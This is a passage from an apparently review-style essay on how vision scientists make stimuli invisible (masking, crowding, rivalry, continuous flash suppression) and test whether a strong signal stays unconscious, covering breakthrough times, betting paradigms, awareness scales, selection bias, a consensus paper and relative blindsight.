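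A mask can leave information in the visual cortex that people cannot use even to choose between two answers. But a trace that appears only after averaging many scanner trials is a poor test of what a strong unconscious signal could do.

### Crowding and binocular rivalry

Crowding leaves much more signal. The target appears away from where the person is looking, and similar objects close around it prevent the person from identifying it. The target can have high contrast and stay on the screen for seconds. He, Cavanagh and Intriligator found in 1996 that a crowded striped pattern still produced an aftereffect specific to its tilt, even though people could not report the tilt. People's early visual areas must therefore have registered the tilt.

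The drawback of crowding is that people usually know something is there. Crowding makes an image impossible to discriminate, while continuous flash suppression makes it impossible to detect (Faivre, Berthet and Kouider, 2014, *Sustained invisibility through crowding and continuous flash suppression*). Crowding can make the tilt of a pattern or the expression on a face unconscious, but seldom the whole object. That is fine for an experiment on expressions, provided the experimenter claims only that the expression was unconscious.

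Binocular rivalry uses competition between the eyes. When each eye is shown a different image, most people see the two images alternately, each for a few seconds, rather than a mixture. *Psychophysical strategies for rendering the normally visible invisible*, a survey of nine ways to remove things from awareness, favors methods of this type, in which awareness changes although nothing on the screen does. However, the switches are hard to predict or control. *Neural processing of visual information under interocular suppression* adds that people sometimes see a patchwork of both images, and that the experimenter has to rely on their reports to know when an image was hidden.

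Rivalry seems to act early in visual processing. *Visual masking* describes an experiment in which people viewed a metacontrast display with the target in one eye and the mask in the other. The mask normally hid the target, but when rivalry suppressed the eye that received the mask, people stopped seeing the mask and could see the target again. Since suppressing the mask also stopped it from hiding the target, rivalry must interrupt processing at or before the stage where metacontrast occurs.

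### Continuous flash suppression

*Continuous flash suppression reduces negative afterimages* (Tsuchiya and Koch, 2005) introduced the method that came to dominate research on prolonged unconscious stimulation. One eye saw collages of coloured shapes, known as Mondrians, with a new one appearing every 100 milliseconds, while the other eye saw a still image. Seventeen people pressed a button as soon as they saw any part of the still image. This took 4.3 seconds on average with an unchanging collage, which produces ordinary rivalry, and 56 seconds with the flashing collages. On 40 of the 272 trials with flashing collages, the participant saw none of the image in three minutes.

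The usual explanation for these long periods is that the brain adapts to an unchanging image, which lets the other eye's image break through, whereas a constantly changing mask prevents adaptation. Adaptation is probably only part of the explanation. Moors, Wagemans and de-Wit (2014), in *Moving Stimuli Are Less Effectively Masked Using Traditional Continuous Flash Suppression (CFS)*, found that a moving mask hid a moving target better than the standard flashing one did, even though the brain should adapt to the moving mask more. They think that similarity between mask and target matters. Zhu, Drewes and Melcher (2016), in *Time for Awareness*, tested masks that changed from 0 to 32 times a second and found the strongest suppression at around 6, with little or none at either extreme. Two laboratories that both use CFS can therefore leave quite different amounts of signal.

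CFS can hide a stimulus for longer because it weakens it, so a stimulus shown for two seconds under CFS does not necessarily leave a stronger signal than one shown for a thirtieth of a second. In a follow-up, *Depth of interocular suppression associated with continuous flash suppression*, Tsuchiya and colleagues measured how much contrast a small probe needed before people could detect it in the suppressed eye. Rivalry raised the threshold about threefold and CFS more than twentyfold.

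A rough calculation shows why longer viewing may not make up for this. Suppose a visible stimulus delivers a d′ of 1 in every 50 milliseconds of viewing, and CFS cuts this to 0.1. If the brain could add up independent samples perfectly, d′ would grow with the square root of their number. Two seconds contains 40 samples, which gives a d′ of 0.1 × √40, or about 0.63. That is still less than the d′ from a single 50-millisecond view of the visible stimulus. Real brains do worse, because they adapt to a constant stimulus and lose information over time.

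Tsuchiya and Koch's original experiments provide some direct evidence of a weakened signal. Someone who stares at a pattern and then looks at a blank screen sees a faint negative of it, called an afterimage. People rated the strength of afterimages on a scale where a fully visible pattern's afterimage was set at 10. They rated the afterimage 5.9 when the pattern appeared in one eye at the same time as the flashes in the other. When the pattern and flashes alternated, so that each eye received the same images as before but never at the same time as the other, the rating was 11.1. The flashes therefore weakened the afterimage only when they suppressed the pattern. In another experiment, a suppressed pattern with 60% contrast left an afterimage as strong as that of a visible pattern with about 43% contrast.

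To test whether the afterimage weakened because people were unaware of the pattern, Tsuchiya and Koch sorted trials by how long each person had glimpsed it. Within a given display, the afterimage was no weaker on trials when the pattern stayed hidden for longer. Afterimages were weaker with displays that suppressed the pattern more reliably. The suppression method itself therefore seems to have weakened the afterimage, with awareness only loosely indicating how strongly the method was working. The evidence is limited, though, because the displays in this comparison did not weaken the afterimage on average, so there was little weakening for awareness to explain.

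Another problem is that people often glimpse things under CFS. In the same data, participants saw no part of the pattern on about 62% of trials with coarse stripes but only 19% with fine stripes, where the pattern was visible for an average of 1.7 of the 5 seconds. Someone who catches a few letters or the edge of a face is partially aware, and that fragment could be enough to produce the effect that the experimenter attributes to unconscious processing.

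An awareness check can miss partial awareness if its question is too hard. Stockart and colleagues give the example of asking whether a hidden scene contains an object that doesn't belong there. A person might see part of the scene, including the object, and still answer at chance, so the experimenter would wrongly classify them as unaware of it. Making the mask stronger solves this problem but weakens the signal again.

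### What breakthrough times measure

Many CFS experiments measure how long a hidden image takes to become visible, rather than asking people about it while it is hidden. In this method, called breaking CFS, the experimenter starts with an invisible image and slowly raises its contrast until the person reports seeing it. Emotional faces become visible sooner than neutral ones, and words in a person's own language sooner than foreign words. Researchers have often inferred that the brain recognised these images unconsciously and brought them into awareness faster.

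Breakthrough times are hard to interpret because they are recorded only once a person has consciously seen the image and pressed a button. One image might break through sooner because its edges are easier to see, because people can recognise it from a smaller fragment, or because they need less evidence before reporting it. None of these requires the brain to have understood the image while it was hidden.

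Alais, Coorey and colleagues (2023), in *A new 'CFS tracking' paradigm reveals uniform suppression depth*, point out that researchers had also been measuring only one of the two thresholds they needed. To claim that CFS suppresses faces less than other images, researchers need to know the contrast at which suppression begins as well as the contrast at which it ends. The 2023 method raises an image's contrast until the person sees it, lowers it until the image vanishes, and repeats this cycle. The difference in contrast between the two thresholds is the depth of suppression.

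Eighteen people viewed faces, objects, gratings, circular and radial patterns, and scrambled images. Faces broke through at a contrast 5.3 decibels lower than scrambled images did, or a little over half the contrast. But faces also stayed visible down to a lower contrast once people had seen them. For every type of image, the contrast at which it broke through was between 14.4 and 14.9 decibels higher than the contrast at which it disappeared again, a factor of more than 5. Faces seem to be easier to see in general, and CFS suppresses them just as deeply as the other images.

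The 15-decibel gap depends on how quickly the contrast changed. It shrank to 9.6 decibels when the change was slow and grew to 19 when it was fast. Alais and colleagues attribute this to adaptation, since a slow change gives the brain longer to adapt. Some of the difference may also arise because people take time to respond, and a fast-changing image moves further past the threshold in the meantime. That delay should affect every type of image alike, so it doesn't account for the results of comparing faces with other images. The researchers acknowledge that they tested a limited range of images, none of which varied in emotion or in whether the parts of a scene belonged together.

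If suppression is equally deep for a face and a meaningless pattern, the simplest explanation is that it happens early, before the visual system has told them apart. Consistent with this, a further study from the same group, *Mask Contrast, but Not Mask Size or Participant Expectations, Modulates Suppression Depth* (Coorey, Davidson and Alais, 2025), found that suppression depth changed with the mask's contrast but not with what people expected to see. This seems to strengthen Hesselmann and Moors's objection to unconscious reading and arithmetic, which was that CFS leaves too little signal for such processes to work with.

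### Unconscious scenes and sums

By the time *On the use of continuous flash suppression* (Yang, Brascamp and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the method, CFS studies had suggested that people unconsciously process hidden images extensively, including their meaning and emotional content. Two of the boldest claims were about scenes and arithmetic.

Mudrik and colleagues reported the first in 2011. They used breaking CFS with photographs in which an object either fitted the scene or did not (for example, a basketball player holding a watermelon). Scenes with the wrong object broke through suppression sooner. To notice that something is out of place, the brain has to identify the object and the setting and relate the two. The result attracted a lot of attention because several theories hold that combining information in this way is what consciousness is for.

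Moors and colleagues tried to replicate the finding in three experiments in 2016, and also tried to rule out simple visual differences between the two sets of photographs. They used Bayesian statistics, which can measure support for the absence of an effect as well as for its presence, and found no convincing evidence that incongruent scenes broke through sooner.

People had also responded more slowly to a visible target after a masked scene with an incongruent object, which seemed to support the original claim without relying on breakthrough times. In 2018 Biderman and Mudrik (an author of the original work) reported that this effect did not replicate either, and that their data favoured there being no effect. They did find that incongruent scenes took longer to process when people saw them briefly but consciously, even if the viewers never noticed what was wrong.

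The replications remove the evidence that people can relate the parts of a scene unconsciously. But they do not show that relating the parts requires consciousness, because the visible scenes probably left a stronger signal than the masked ones.

Sklar and colleagues reported in 2012 that people could solve arithmetic problems they never consciously saw. Participants were shown a problem such as 9 − 3 − 4 under CFS for up to two seconds and then read a visible number aloud. They were faster when the number was the correct answer. The effect appeared for subtraction but not for addition, which is odd, since addition is, if anything, easier.

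In 2018 Moors and Hesselmann reanalysed the data. The original analysis had allowed for differences between participants but not for differences between the numbers they read aloud. After allowing for both, there was still some evidence of an effect, but it was generally weak. They also found several other problems:

- The data did not support a real difference between subtraction and addition when they tested that difference directly.
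- In other experiments with hidden numbers, responses slow down as the target number gets further from the hidden one. These data showed no such pattern around the correct answer.
- Response times on single trials could not reveal whether the visible number was the correct answer, as one might expect if people were solving the problem every time.

Moors and Hesselmann also cited a failed replication and judged the evidence for unconscious arithmetic inconclusive, which seems right. A slight speed-up would show only that the suppressed stimulus had some influence, and because the method raises detection thresholds twentyfold, a failure would not show that arithmetic requires consciousness.

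### Ranking the methods

If methods differ in where they interrupt processing, it should be possible to put them in order. Breitmeyer attempted this in *Psychophysical "blinding" methods reveal a functional hierarchy of unconscious visual processing* (2015). From the methods that allow the highest level of unconscious processing to those that allow the lowest, the order is:

1. Object-substitution masking, in which a sparse mask, such as four dots around the target, stays on the screen after the target has gone
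2. Crowding
3. The attentional blink, in which people miss a target because they are still occupied with an earlier one
4. Backward pattern masking
5. Metacontrast masking
6. Continuous flash suppression
7. Sandwich masking
8. Single-flash interocular suppression, a brief relative of CFS
9. Binocular rivalry

The list gives reason not to treat "unconscious" as a single condition. Failing to find unconscious reading under rivalry, for example, is weak evidence about what might happen under crowding. Breitmeyer calls the order tentative, and it rests on experiments that used different stimuli, tasks and tests of awareness. Kaunitz, Fracasso and colleagues (2014), in *Waves of visibility*, note that the depth of suppression depends on how the method and the type of stimulus interact, which is a reason to doubt any fixed ranking.

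The order is also a poor guide to signal strength. Rivalry comes last, three places below CFS, yet it raised detection thresholds only about threefold, while CFS raised them more than twentyfold. A method that acts earlier can therefore suppress the signal less. An experimenter who wants a strong unconscious signal needs to know both where a method acts and how much of the signal it removes.

*Continuous flash suppression and monocular pattern masking impact subjective awareness similarly* (Knotts, Lau and Peters, 2018) compares some of these methods to test whether any removes more awareness than another for the same loss of ability. Such a method would be valuable because it would leave a stronger signal at the same level of awareness.

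On each trial, participants saw two half-second intervals, each containing a grating tilted left or right and hidden by a different method. In the first experiment, one interval used sandwich masking, with the grating on screen for 26.7 milliseconds in the middle of a series of five masks. The other used CFS, with the same series of masks shown to one eye while the grating shown to the other eye faded in over 173 milliseconds, stayed at its peak for 26.7 and faded out. Participants first bet on the interval in which they felt more confident of the tilt, then reported the tilt in both. The researchers varied the contrast of each grating over five levels so that they could compare bets on the two methods at equal d′.

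Having people bet on one of two intervals is meant to address the criterion problem, because caution about reporting awareness doesn't favor either interval. If CFS removed more awareness than masking at equal d′, people should have bet on the CFS interval less than half the time.

They did not. In the three experiments, the methods compared as follows:

| Methods compared | Participants | Average grating contrast | Bets on the between-eye method at equal d′ (95% confidence interval) |
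|---|---|---|---|
| CFS and sandwich masking | 20 | 23% and 35% | 47–56% |
| Interocular suppression and sandwich masking | 19 | 16% and 31% | 48–52% |
| CFS and backward masking | 19 | 18% and 9% | 47–54% |

In the second experiment, the grating in the interocular condition had the same brief timing as the masked one, so the two intervals differed only in which eye received the masks. People still needed about twice the contrast under sandwich masking. This suggests that the methods disrupt vision in different ways, even though awareness and accuracy fell together under all of them. With backward masking alone, a contrast of 9% was enough, presumably because no earlier mask interfered with the grating.

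Knotts and colleagues conclude that people cannot discriminate tilt unconsciously under any of these methods. They acknowledge that the comparison alone does not show this, because all the methods might allow the same amount of unconscious discrimination. To rule that out, they rely on an earlier experiment by Peters and Lau, who found none under sandwich masking. *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* lists other studies in which the two kinds of measure agreed under CFS and pattern masking.

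The researchers could rule out a large average difference between the methods, of 0.8 standard deviations, but not a modest one. Participants may also have ignored the instruction to judge their confidence about the grating's tilt and bet on whichever grating was easier to detect. The CFS lasted only half a second, with blank gaps between the masks, whereas the original method ran for minutes without a break. The researchers suggest testing methods that differ more from each other, such as masking and crowding, or metacontrast and interocular suppression.

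Their results are also hard to reconcile with Breitmeyer's order. Other researchers had found that hidden tools and faces influenced later responses more under backward masking than under CFS. Knotts and colleagues think that such rankings, even if they hold for indirect effects, do not apply to direct judgements about a stimulus. The earlier studies may also have left a stronger signal under one method than under the other, in which case some of the ranking would disappear if experimenters matched the methods for d′.

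### Always hidden or hidden on some trials

Whichever method they use, experimenters have to decide how strongly to suppress the stimulus. They can suppress it so much that nobody ever sees it, or they can present it at threshold, so that people see it on some trials and not others, and then sort the trials by what people report.

Always hiding the stimulus protects better against stray awareness, but it tends to destroy the signal. Ideally the experimenter would set the suppression just below the point where people begin to see anything, but this point is hard to find. Before the scanning experiment, Stein and colleagues tested nine levels of mask contrast on 17 people to find one that would reduce them to guessing, and only the strongest, 100%, did. They used it for everybody because estimates for individuals were unreliable, and they admit that some participants may have had a weaker signal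 than necessary.

Experimenters who always hide a stimulus also need visible stimuli for comparison, which must differ physically from the hidden ones. According to Stockart and colleagues, mixing visible stimuli into the same session can keep people motivated through a tedious task, but it can also make the hidden stimuli easier to see, or make people more reluctant to say they saw a faint one.

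Presenting stimuli at threshold leaves more signal. In the other half of the experiment by Stein and colleagues, the computer raised the mask's contrast by 4% whenever a participant reported seeing the picture and lowered it by 4% whenever they did not, which kept the picture visible on roughly half the trials. When participants said they had absolutely no idea what the picture was, their average d′ was 1.20, which corresponds to about 73% correct if they were unbiased. Activity in the regions specialised for faces and places clearly distinguished the two kinds of picture, whereas it had barely done so with the strongest mask. So two laboratories using the same pictures and the same kind of mask could reach different conclusions about how far unconscious processing goes if one always hid the pictures and the other showed them at threshold.

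As in the colour-word experiment, sorting trials by awareness also partly sorts them by signal strength. When people reported seeing the picture, d′ was 3.50, almost three times as high as when they didn't, though the masks were only slightly weaker (8% contrast on average, against 12%). The criterion problem applies here too, and discarding the seen trials can also create statistical errors.

*New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes threshold experiments that found a striking difference between seen and unseen primes. Seen primes affected both fast and slow responses to the target, while unseen primes affected only the faster half (around 550 milliseconds) and not the slower half (around 700). Awareness may keep information available for longer, but Jimenez and colleagues point out that attention varies between trials, so the unseen primes may have produced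 a weaker signal, which would fade sooner.

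## Showing that a strong signal is really unconscious

In the scanning experiment by Stein and colleagues, people told faces from houses with a d′ of 1.20 on trials where they said they had no idea what the picture was. A signal that strong would be a fairer test of unconscious processing than the weak signals left by heavy masking, but an experimenter first has to show that it is unconscious. Requiring chance performance would rule out any signal this strong, and relying on what people report brings back the criterion problem.

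Michel argued in *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* (2023) that researchers are often too strict about what counts as unconscious, both because they treat above-chance guessing as a sign of awareness and because they ask whether people detected anything at all. Stockart and colleagues give the example of an experiment on facial expressions in which someone glimpses a hairline but has no experience of the expression. That person would pass a detection test, but any effect of the expression could still be unconscious.

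*Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* argues the opposite, that researchers have overestimated unconscious perception because awareness comes in degrees and parts. People can be aware of a colour without the form, or of a rough shape without knowing what it is. Several apparent cases of unconscious perception disappeared when researchers replaced a yes-or-no question with a graded scale. If this is right, a person who correctly guesses "face" may have briefly been aware of something round.

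### Brain activity under the two tests

Stein and colleagues call a picture objectively invisible when people cannot discriminate it, and subjectively invisible when they say they did not see it. They told participants to answer "visible" even if they had only a vague idea of the picture's category, so participants should have reported many faint experiences as "visible".

When pictures were visible, brain activity in the areas specialised for faces and places carried more information about their category than activity in the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex. The pattern was similar for subjectively invisible pictures, though there was less information overall. For objectively invisible pictures, the little information that remained was about the same throughout the visual areas.

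The difference was largest in the specialised areas. Stein and colleagues measured the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. For category information in these areas, the Bayes factor was about 59,000 when the pictures were subjectively invisible. When they were objectively invisible, it was 1.9, which is very weak evidence.

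This could be what an unconscious signal looks like when a mask has not destroyed most of it, or it could be the activity that accompanies a faint experience. We cannot tell which from the scans without an independent way of identifying conscious activity. Jimenez and colleagues add that the masks had much higher contrast in the objectively invisible condition. The masks may therefore have just left different amounts of signal, so the results do not show that the two tests identify different kinds of unconscious processing.

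### Betting on one of two answers

In *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, Peters and Lau (2015) tried to avoid the criterion problem with the kind of bet that Knotts, Lau and Peters later used to compare masking with CFS. They had surveyed researchers and found that 94% believed in unconscious processing, though 64% did not think anyone had convincingly demonstrated it.

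In their experiment, nine people saw two brief displays on each trial. One contained a striped pattern tilted left or right, shown for 33 to 40 milliseconds with three masks before it and three after. The other contained only the masks. Participants named a tilt for each display and bet on the answer they felt more confident about. They earned points for correct answers and for betting on correct answers. The researchers told them that both displays contained a pattern but one might be harder to judge. Each person completed 2,600 trials, at contrasts that produced accuracy ranging from chance to nearly perfect.

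If people perceived the tilt unconsciously, getting it right would feel the same as guessing about a blank display. They would name the tilt correctly more than half the time, but bet on the display with the pattern only half the time.

Peters and Lau found no sign of this. Once people could discriminate the tilt above chance, they also bet on the correct display above chance. The results were very similar when three of the participants repeated the experiment with feedback on their bets, knowing that one display was blank. They were also very similar in a control study where people judged which display looked more visible, which suggests that people were not relying on a hunch without any visual experience.

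When people were right about the tilt 75% of the time, they bet on the pattern about 69% of the time. Peters and Lau compared this with an ideal observer, a simulated person who makes the best possible use of noisy evidence. The ideal observer also bet on the pattern less often than it got the tilt right, so the gap need not mean that people were partly unaware of the pattern. Betting involves the noise in both displays, whereas naming the tilt involves the noise in only one. On some trials, the noise in the blank display looks more like a clear tilt than the real pattern does, and even an ideal observer then bets on the blank.

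Peters and Lau also gave the simulated observer poorer access to its own evidence by adding noise to its bets but not to its judgements of tilt. The model explained an average of 56.5% of the variation in people's responses with no added noise, and 56.3%, 55.5% and 53.9% with three increasing amounts of noise. The overall decline was statistically significant, but the first drop was only 0.2 percentage points, and three of the twelve sets of data fitted slightly better with a little noise than with none. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large gap between performance and awareness, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

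Peters and Lau conclude that if people can discriminate a stimulus, they probably experience it. This would undermine claims of unconscious working memory or error detection when the only evidence of unawareness is that people denied seeing something. It would also mean that the d′ of 1.20 in the scanning experiment came from pictures people had faintly seen. But Peters and Lau's experiment used one kind of pattern and one kind of masking, and did not test indirect effects such as priming, in which a hidden stimulus changes the response to a visible one.

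### Whether the bets measure awareness

People might have bet on the display with the pattern because they saw something flicker there, without experiencing its tilt. Michel and others use the term "criterion content fallacy" for the assumption that someone who is aware of any part of a stimulus is aware of the part that matters for the task. If people can detect a pattern whenever they can discriminate its tilt, the betting design would miss any unconscious perception of the tilt.

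Peters and Lau had a partial answer. As the contrast increased, people bet more often on their correct answers, but still bet on incorrect ones only about half the time. If they were just betting on the display that contained something, they should have bet on it more often whether or not they had the tilt right. Their bets therefore reflected how well they had perceived the tilt. However, this check works best at high contrast, when the pattern is easy to see. Near threshold, where unconscious perception seems most likely, people bet on both kinds of answer about half the time, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart.

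A newer version of the design puts a stimulus in both displays but the relevant feature in only one. Amerio and colleagues (2024) used it in *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*. A vernier stimulus is a pair of lines placed end to end, and the offset is a small sideways shift between them. Both displays contain lines, so seeing that something appeared does not help people choose between them. If people can tell the direction of the shift but the two displays seem equally visible to them, this is evidence of unconscious perception of the shift. Amerio and colleagues found some signs of this but no conclusive evidence, and their data fitted best with people having slightly imperfect awareness of the evidence they were using. Elosegi, Mei and Soto (2024) applied the same approach to ensemble perception, in which people judge a group of items as a whole.

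Results for facial expressions also depend on the method. Rajananda, Zhu and Peters reported in 2020 that ordinary observers showed no evidence of unconscious perception of facial emotion when they had to choose between two intervals. Jimenez and colleagues describe a later experiment with masked faces that had the opposite result. The researchers modelled how well people discriminated expressions at each level of awareness, and found above-chance discrimination where awareness was unlikely. But people reported awareness on few trials, and the boundary between likely and unlikely awareness depended on assumptions about how an ideal observer would respond.

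The philosopher Ian Phillips raised a different doubt in 2021, about whether choosing between two intervals is a subjective measure at all. Only one of the displays contains the pattern, so the choice has a right answer, just as the question about tilt does. If an unconscious signal can help someone guess the tilt, it might also help them pick the right display. Success at betting is therefore weaker evidence of awareness than Peters and Lau suggest. Failure would be more informative, because if someone can guess the tilt correctly but can't tell which display contains the pattern, there is little reason to think they are aware of it.

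### Ratings and cautious observers

Showing two displays on every trial doubles the length of an experiment, and many researchers use the Perceptual Awareness Scale instead. Its four levels come from people's descriptions of their own experiences. The middle levels are meant to capture faint experiences that a yes-or-no question might miss.

Fahrenfort and colleagues (2024), in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, found that the scale does not prevent differences in caution from distorting the results. The cautious and relaxed observers introduced earlier, who both had a d′ of 1 for a pattern's tilt, show how this happens. If an experimenter sorts their trials by what they report, the results are:

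| Observer | Trials reported as seen | Accuracy on seen trials | Accuracy on unseen trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2% | 94% | 69% |
| Relaxed | 66% | 76% | 56% |

A cautious observer seems to have better conscious and unconscious perception than a less cautious one, although both observers receive the same evidence. Instructions that make people more cautious could therefore appear to strengthen the unconscious signal.

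Sandberg and Overgaard (2025), in *Comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures'*, reply that few researchers treat awareness ratings as flawless, and that they themselves have never claimed the scale is free of criterion effects. In *Response to comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity'*, Fahrenfort and colleagues agree that the basic problem was already known, but say they were the first to show that cautious reporting inflates estimates of both conscious and unconscious processing. Neither side thinks a rating of "no experience" is enough to show that a signal is unconscious.

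### Discarding people who seem to be aware

Researchers often measure awareness and then discard participants who perform above chance, or trials on which people reported seeing the stimulus. David Shanks showed in 2017 that this can make conscious processing look unconscious. The cause is regression to the mean, in which people who get extreme scores partly by luck tend to score closer to their usual level the next time.

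Suppose 100 people cannot see a hidden prime, and another 100 can see it a little, with a true accuracy of 60% on a forced choice. The prime speeds up responses by 20 milliseconds in people who can see it and has no effect on the rest. The experimenter gives everyone a 40-trial awareness test and keeps those who score 55% or less.

About 79 of the people who cannot see the prime will pass this screening, along with about 31 of the people who can but made unlucky guesses. These 110 people score 48% on average, so they appear to be guessing. Yet their responses are nearly 6 milliseconds faster on average, entirely because of the 31 who can see the prime. If all 110 took the awareness test again, their average score would rise to about 53%.

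A longer awareness test would lead to fewer of these mistakes, but researchers often use most of their trials to measure the hidden stimulus's effect. Stockart and colleagues cite a reanalysis of twelve studies that averaged 82 trials for the objective awareness test and 335 for the effect. Some statistical methods allow for errors in both measures, but Jimenez and colleagues point out that these methods still depend on the awareness test, and that conscious effects can still look unconscious if the test is too insensitive.

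This problem is worse for small effects than for strong signals. In the scanning experiment, people were right on about 73% of "invisible" trials and 96% of "visible" ones. If people were at chance whenever they saw nothing, roughly half of the "invisible" trials would have to be mislabeled visible trials to produce that accuracy. People are unlikely to have pressed the wrong button that often. A more plausible alternative to unconscious perception is that people were faintly aware of what they were shown on many of the trials.

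### Comparing direct and indirect effects on the same scale

Even without discarding any participants, an experimenter can find a clear priming effect and chance performance on the awareness test only because the priming measure was more precise. Meyen and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers should instead show that the hidden stimulus has a larger effect on the indirect measure than on the direct one, with both on the same scale. One way is to guess from each response time which kind of prime appeared, then compare the accuracy of those guesses with the accuracy of people's own answers about the prime.

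For example, suppose matching primes make responses 8 milliseconds faster, and response times vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. Average response times with matching and non-matching primes then differ by only 0.08 standard deviations, so the best possible guesses about whether the prime matched, based on single response times, would be right 51.6% of the time. Suppose people's direct answers about the prime are also right 51.6% of the time.

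An experiment might have 20 participants, each completing 335 priming trials and 82 awareness trials. If we ignore differences between participants, the usual test would detect the priming effect about nine times in ten but miss the above-chance awareness scores nearly two times in three. The experimenter would probably report priming without awareness, even though both measures contained the same amount of information about the prime.

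Stockart and colleagues list several studies that made this comparison and did not find a larger indirect effect. The effects may have come from conscious perception, or turning response times into right-or-wrong guesses may have made the indirect measure less sensitive.

A strong unconscious signal could also drive people's direct answers, as many researchers think happens in blindsight, and it could then affect the direct and indirect measures equally. A larger effect on the indirect measure is good evidence of unconscious processing, but finding no difference does not show that people were aware.

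### The attempt at a consensus

Stockart and 31 colleagues tried to agree on how to deal with such problems. The researchers discussed and voted on methods at three meetings, revised the proposals while writing their paper, and then voted again. They adopted ten recommendations that at least two thirds of the group supported, and listed nine issues they could not settle. Michel and Megan Peters took part in the meetings and much of the writing, but withdrew as authors.

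The group wants researchers to measure awareness on the same trials as the effect they are studying, because awareness varies from trial to trial. It also recommends including trials with no stimulus, to measure how often people report seeing something that isn't there. When subjective and objective measures of awareness disagree, researchers should explain which theory their interpretation depends on. If they have only one kind of measure, they should call the stimulus "subjectively invisible" or "objectively indiscriminable" instead of "unconscious".

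The two recommendations with the least support both concern the Perceptual Awareness Scale. Seventy-eight percent preferred it to other subjective measures. Eighty-five percent agreed that researchers should not count a "brief glimpse" as unaware, up from 71% in an earlier draft by Stockart and colleagues. The majority reasoned that someone who had a brief glimpse had experienced something, but the minority replied that the person might not have experienced the feature that mattered.

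This disagreement matters a lot for strong signals. If "brief glimpse" means "I saw something but have no idea what it was", those trials may be among the best cases of a strong signal for an unconscious feature, and the majority's rule would discard them. If it means "I vaguely saw something", they may well include partial awareness of the feature. Stockart and colleagues acknowledge that studies define the label differently, and suggest analysing each level separately when there are enough trials. Researchers studying strong unconscious signals should also define the levels in terms of the feature rather than the whole stimulus.

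The group warns that suppressing a stimulus until everyone performs at chance can destroy its signal. It thinks a more practical approach is to accept some awareness, exclude the affected people or trials, and correct for the resulting bias. Its members could not agree whether to hide stimuli on every trial or present them near threshold, and the group calls for new ways to suppress awareness while preserving strong signals.

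Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer (2024), in *Functional dissociations versus post-hoc selection*, object that the group still accepts excluding data after the fact. They prefer experiments in which the same change to a display affects awareness and behaviour differently. Such experiments do not require anyone to be completely unaware. *Zero awareness remains problematic* also recommends a different research strategy and argues that several of the group's recommendations are unlikely to reduce the existing ambiguities.

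Phillips argues in *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science* that even if everyone followed all ten recommendations, researchers would still find people who discriminate a stimulus but deny seeing it. They would still disagree about whether those people perceived it unconsciously or had a weak experience they did not report. Phillips thinks researchers can only settle this by working out how the measures relate to consciousness. *If consensus on studying unconscious processing is the answer* similarly calls for a better definition of what counts as conscious.

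Stockart and colleagues concede that the disagreement is partly theoretical, but they think researchers with different theories can still learn from the same data if a study reports both kinds of measure. That seems right for some questions. A d′ of 1.20 with reports of no awareness shows that people can discriminate a stimulus well while reporting little or no experience of it, though it may not show that the signal was wholly unconscious. An experimenter can still test whether people do better on a further task when they report more experience but discriminate the stimulus equally well.

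## Equal performance with different awareness in healthy observers

This kind of test requires two displays that people discriminate equally well, even though they report seeing one more often than the other. Lau and Passingham (2006) produced such a pair with metacontrast masking in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*. They named the effect relative blindsight, after the patients who can discriminate things they deny seeing. The comparison is loose, because healthy people in these experiments report seeing the stimulus on many trials in both conditions, just less often in one.

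On each trial, a square or a diamond appeared briefly, followed by a mask around where its edges had been. Participants chose between "square" and "diamond", then said whether they had seen the shape or guessed. The researchers varied the delay between the onset of the shape and the onset of the mask (the SOA). Accuracy was high when the two started together, fell as the delay grew, and then recovered, so accuracy plotted against delay formed a U. People can therefore be equally accurate at one short delay and one long one.

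Lau and Passingham chose delays of 33 and 100 milliseconds. Accuracy was very similar at the two delays, but at the shorter delay people more often said they had guessed. Morales, Chiang and Lau (2015), in *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness*, put this difference in reported guessing at only about 10%.

Lau and Passingham also scanned people's brains at both delays. The mid-dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active at the longer delay, and further analysis suggested that the timing difference did not explain this. Activity in the parietal cortex did not differ between the delays, even by lenient statistical standards, but it was higher for correct answers than for mistakes. In extracts quoted in MindBlog's *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (2006), Lau and Passingham suggest that some of the parietal activity in earlier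 studies of consciousness may have reflected better performance.

The difference in reports seems to be reproducible. Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, replicated it with 30 students, though they dispute what it means. In 2016, Maniscalco and Lau, in *The signal processing architecture underlying subjective reports of sensory awareness*, tested 59 students at eight delays from 0 to 117 milliseconds, with 100 trials at each. The students rated on a four-point scale how clearly they had seen the shape. Their ratings rose roughly linearly with accuracy, except at the 17-millisecond delay, where the students were about as accurate as at 100 or 117 milliseconds but gave much lower ratings.

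That pattern comes from the 20 students who showed the effect most strongly, out of 39 whose data were clean enough to analyse. Maniscalco and Lau also report an average effect of 0.41 rating points across all 59, significantly above zero. But they calculated each person's effect as the largest deviation from the straight line at any delay, ignoring its direction. Random noise alone would make that number positive, so the significance test provides little evidence about whether the effect is real or how common it is.

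### How equal sensitivity can produce unequal reports

Suppose, as before, that the evidence on each trial is a single number, negative for a square and positive for a diamond. The person answers "diamond" whenever it is above 0, and says "seen" whenever it is more than 2 units from 0 in either direction. Two displays could then produce the following results:

| Display | Average evidence for square and diamond | Spread | d′ | Accuracy | Trials reported as seen |
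|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 and +1 | 1 | 2 | 84% | 16% |
| B | −2 and +2 | 2 | 2 | 84% | 52% |

With either display, noise causes a mistake only if it shifts the evidence by more than one standard deviation, so accuracy is the same. But the cut-off for "seen" is one standard deviation above the average diamond in display A, and at the average diamond in display B. Half of B's diamonds exceed this cut-off, and another 2% produce such misleading evidence that the person reports clearly seeing a square.

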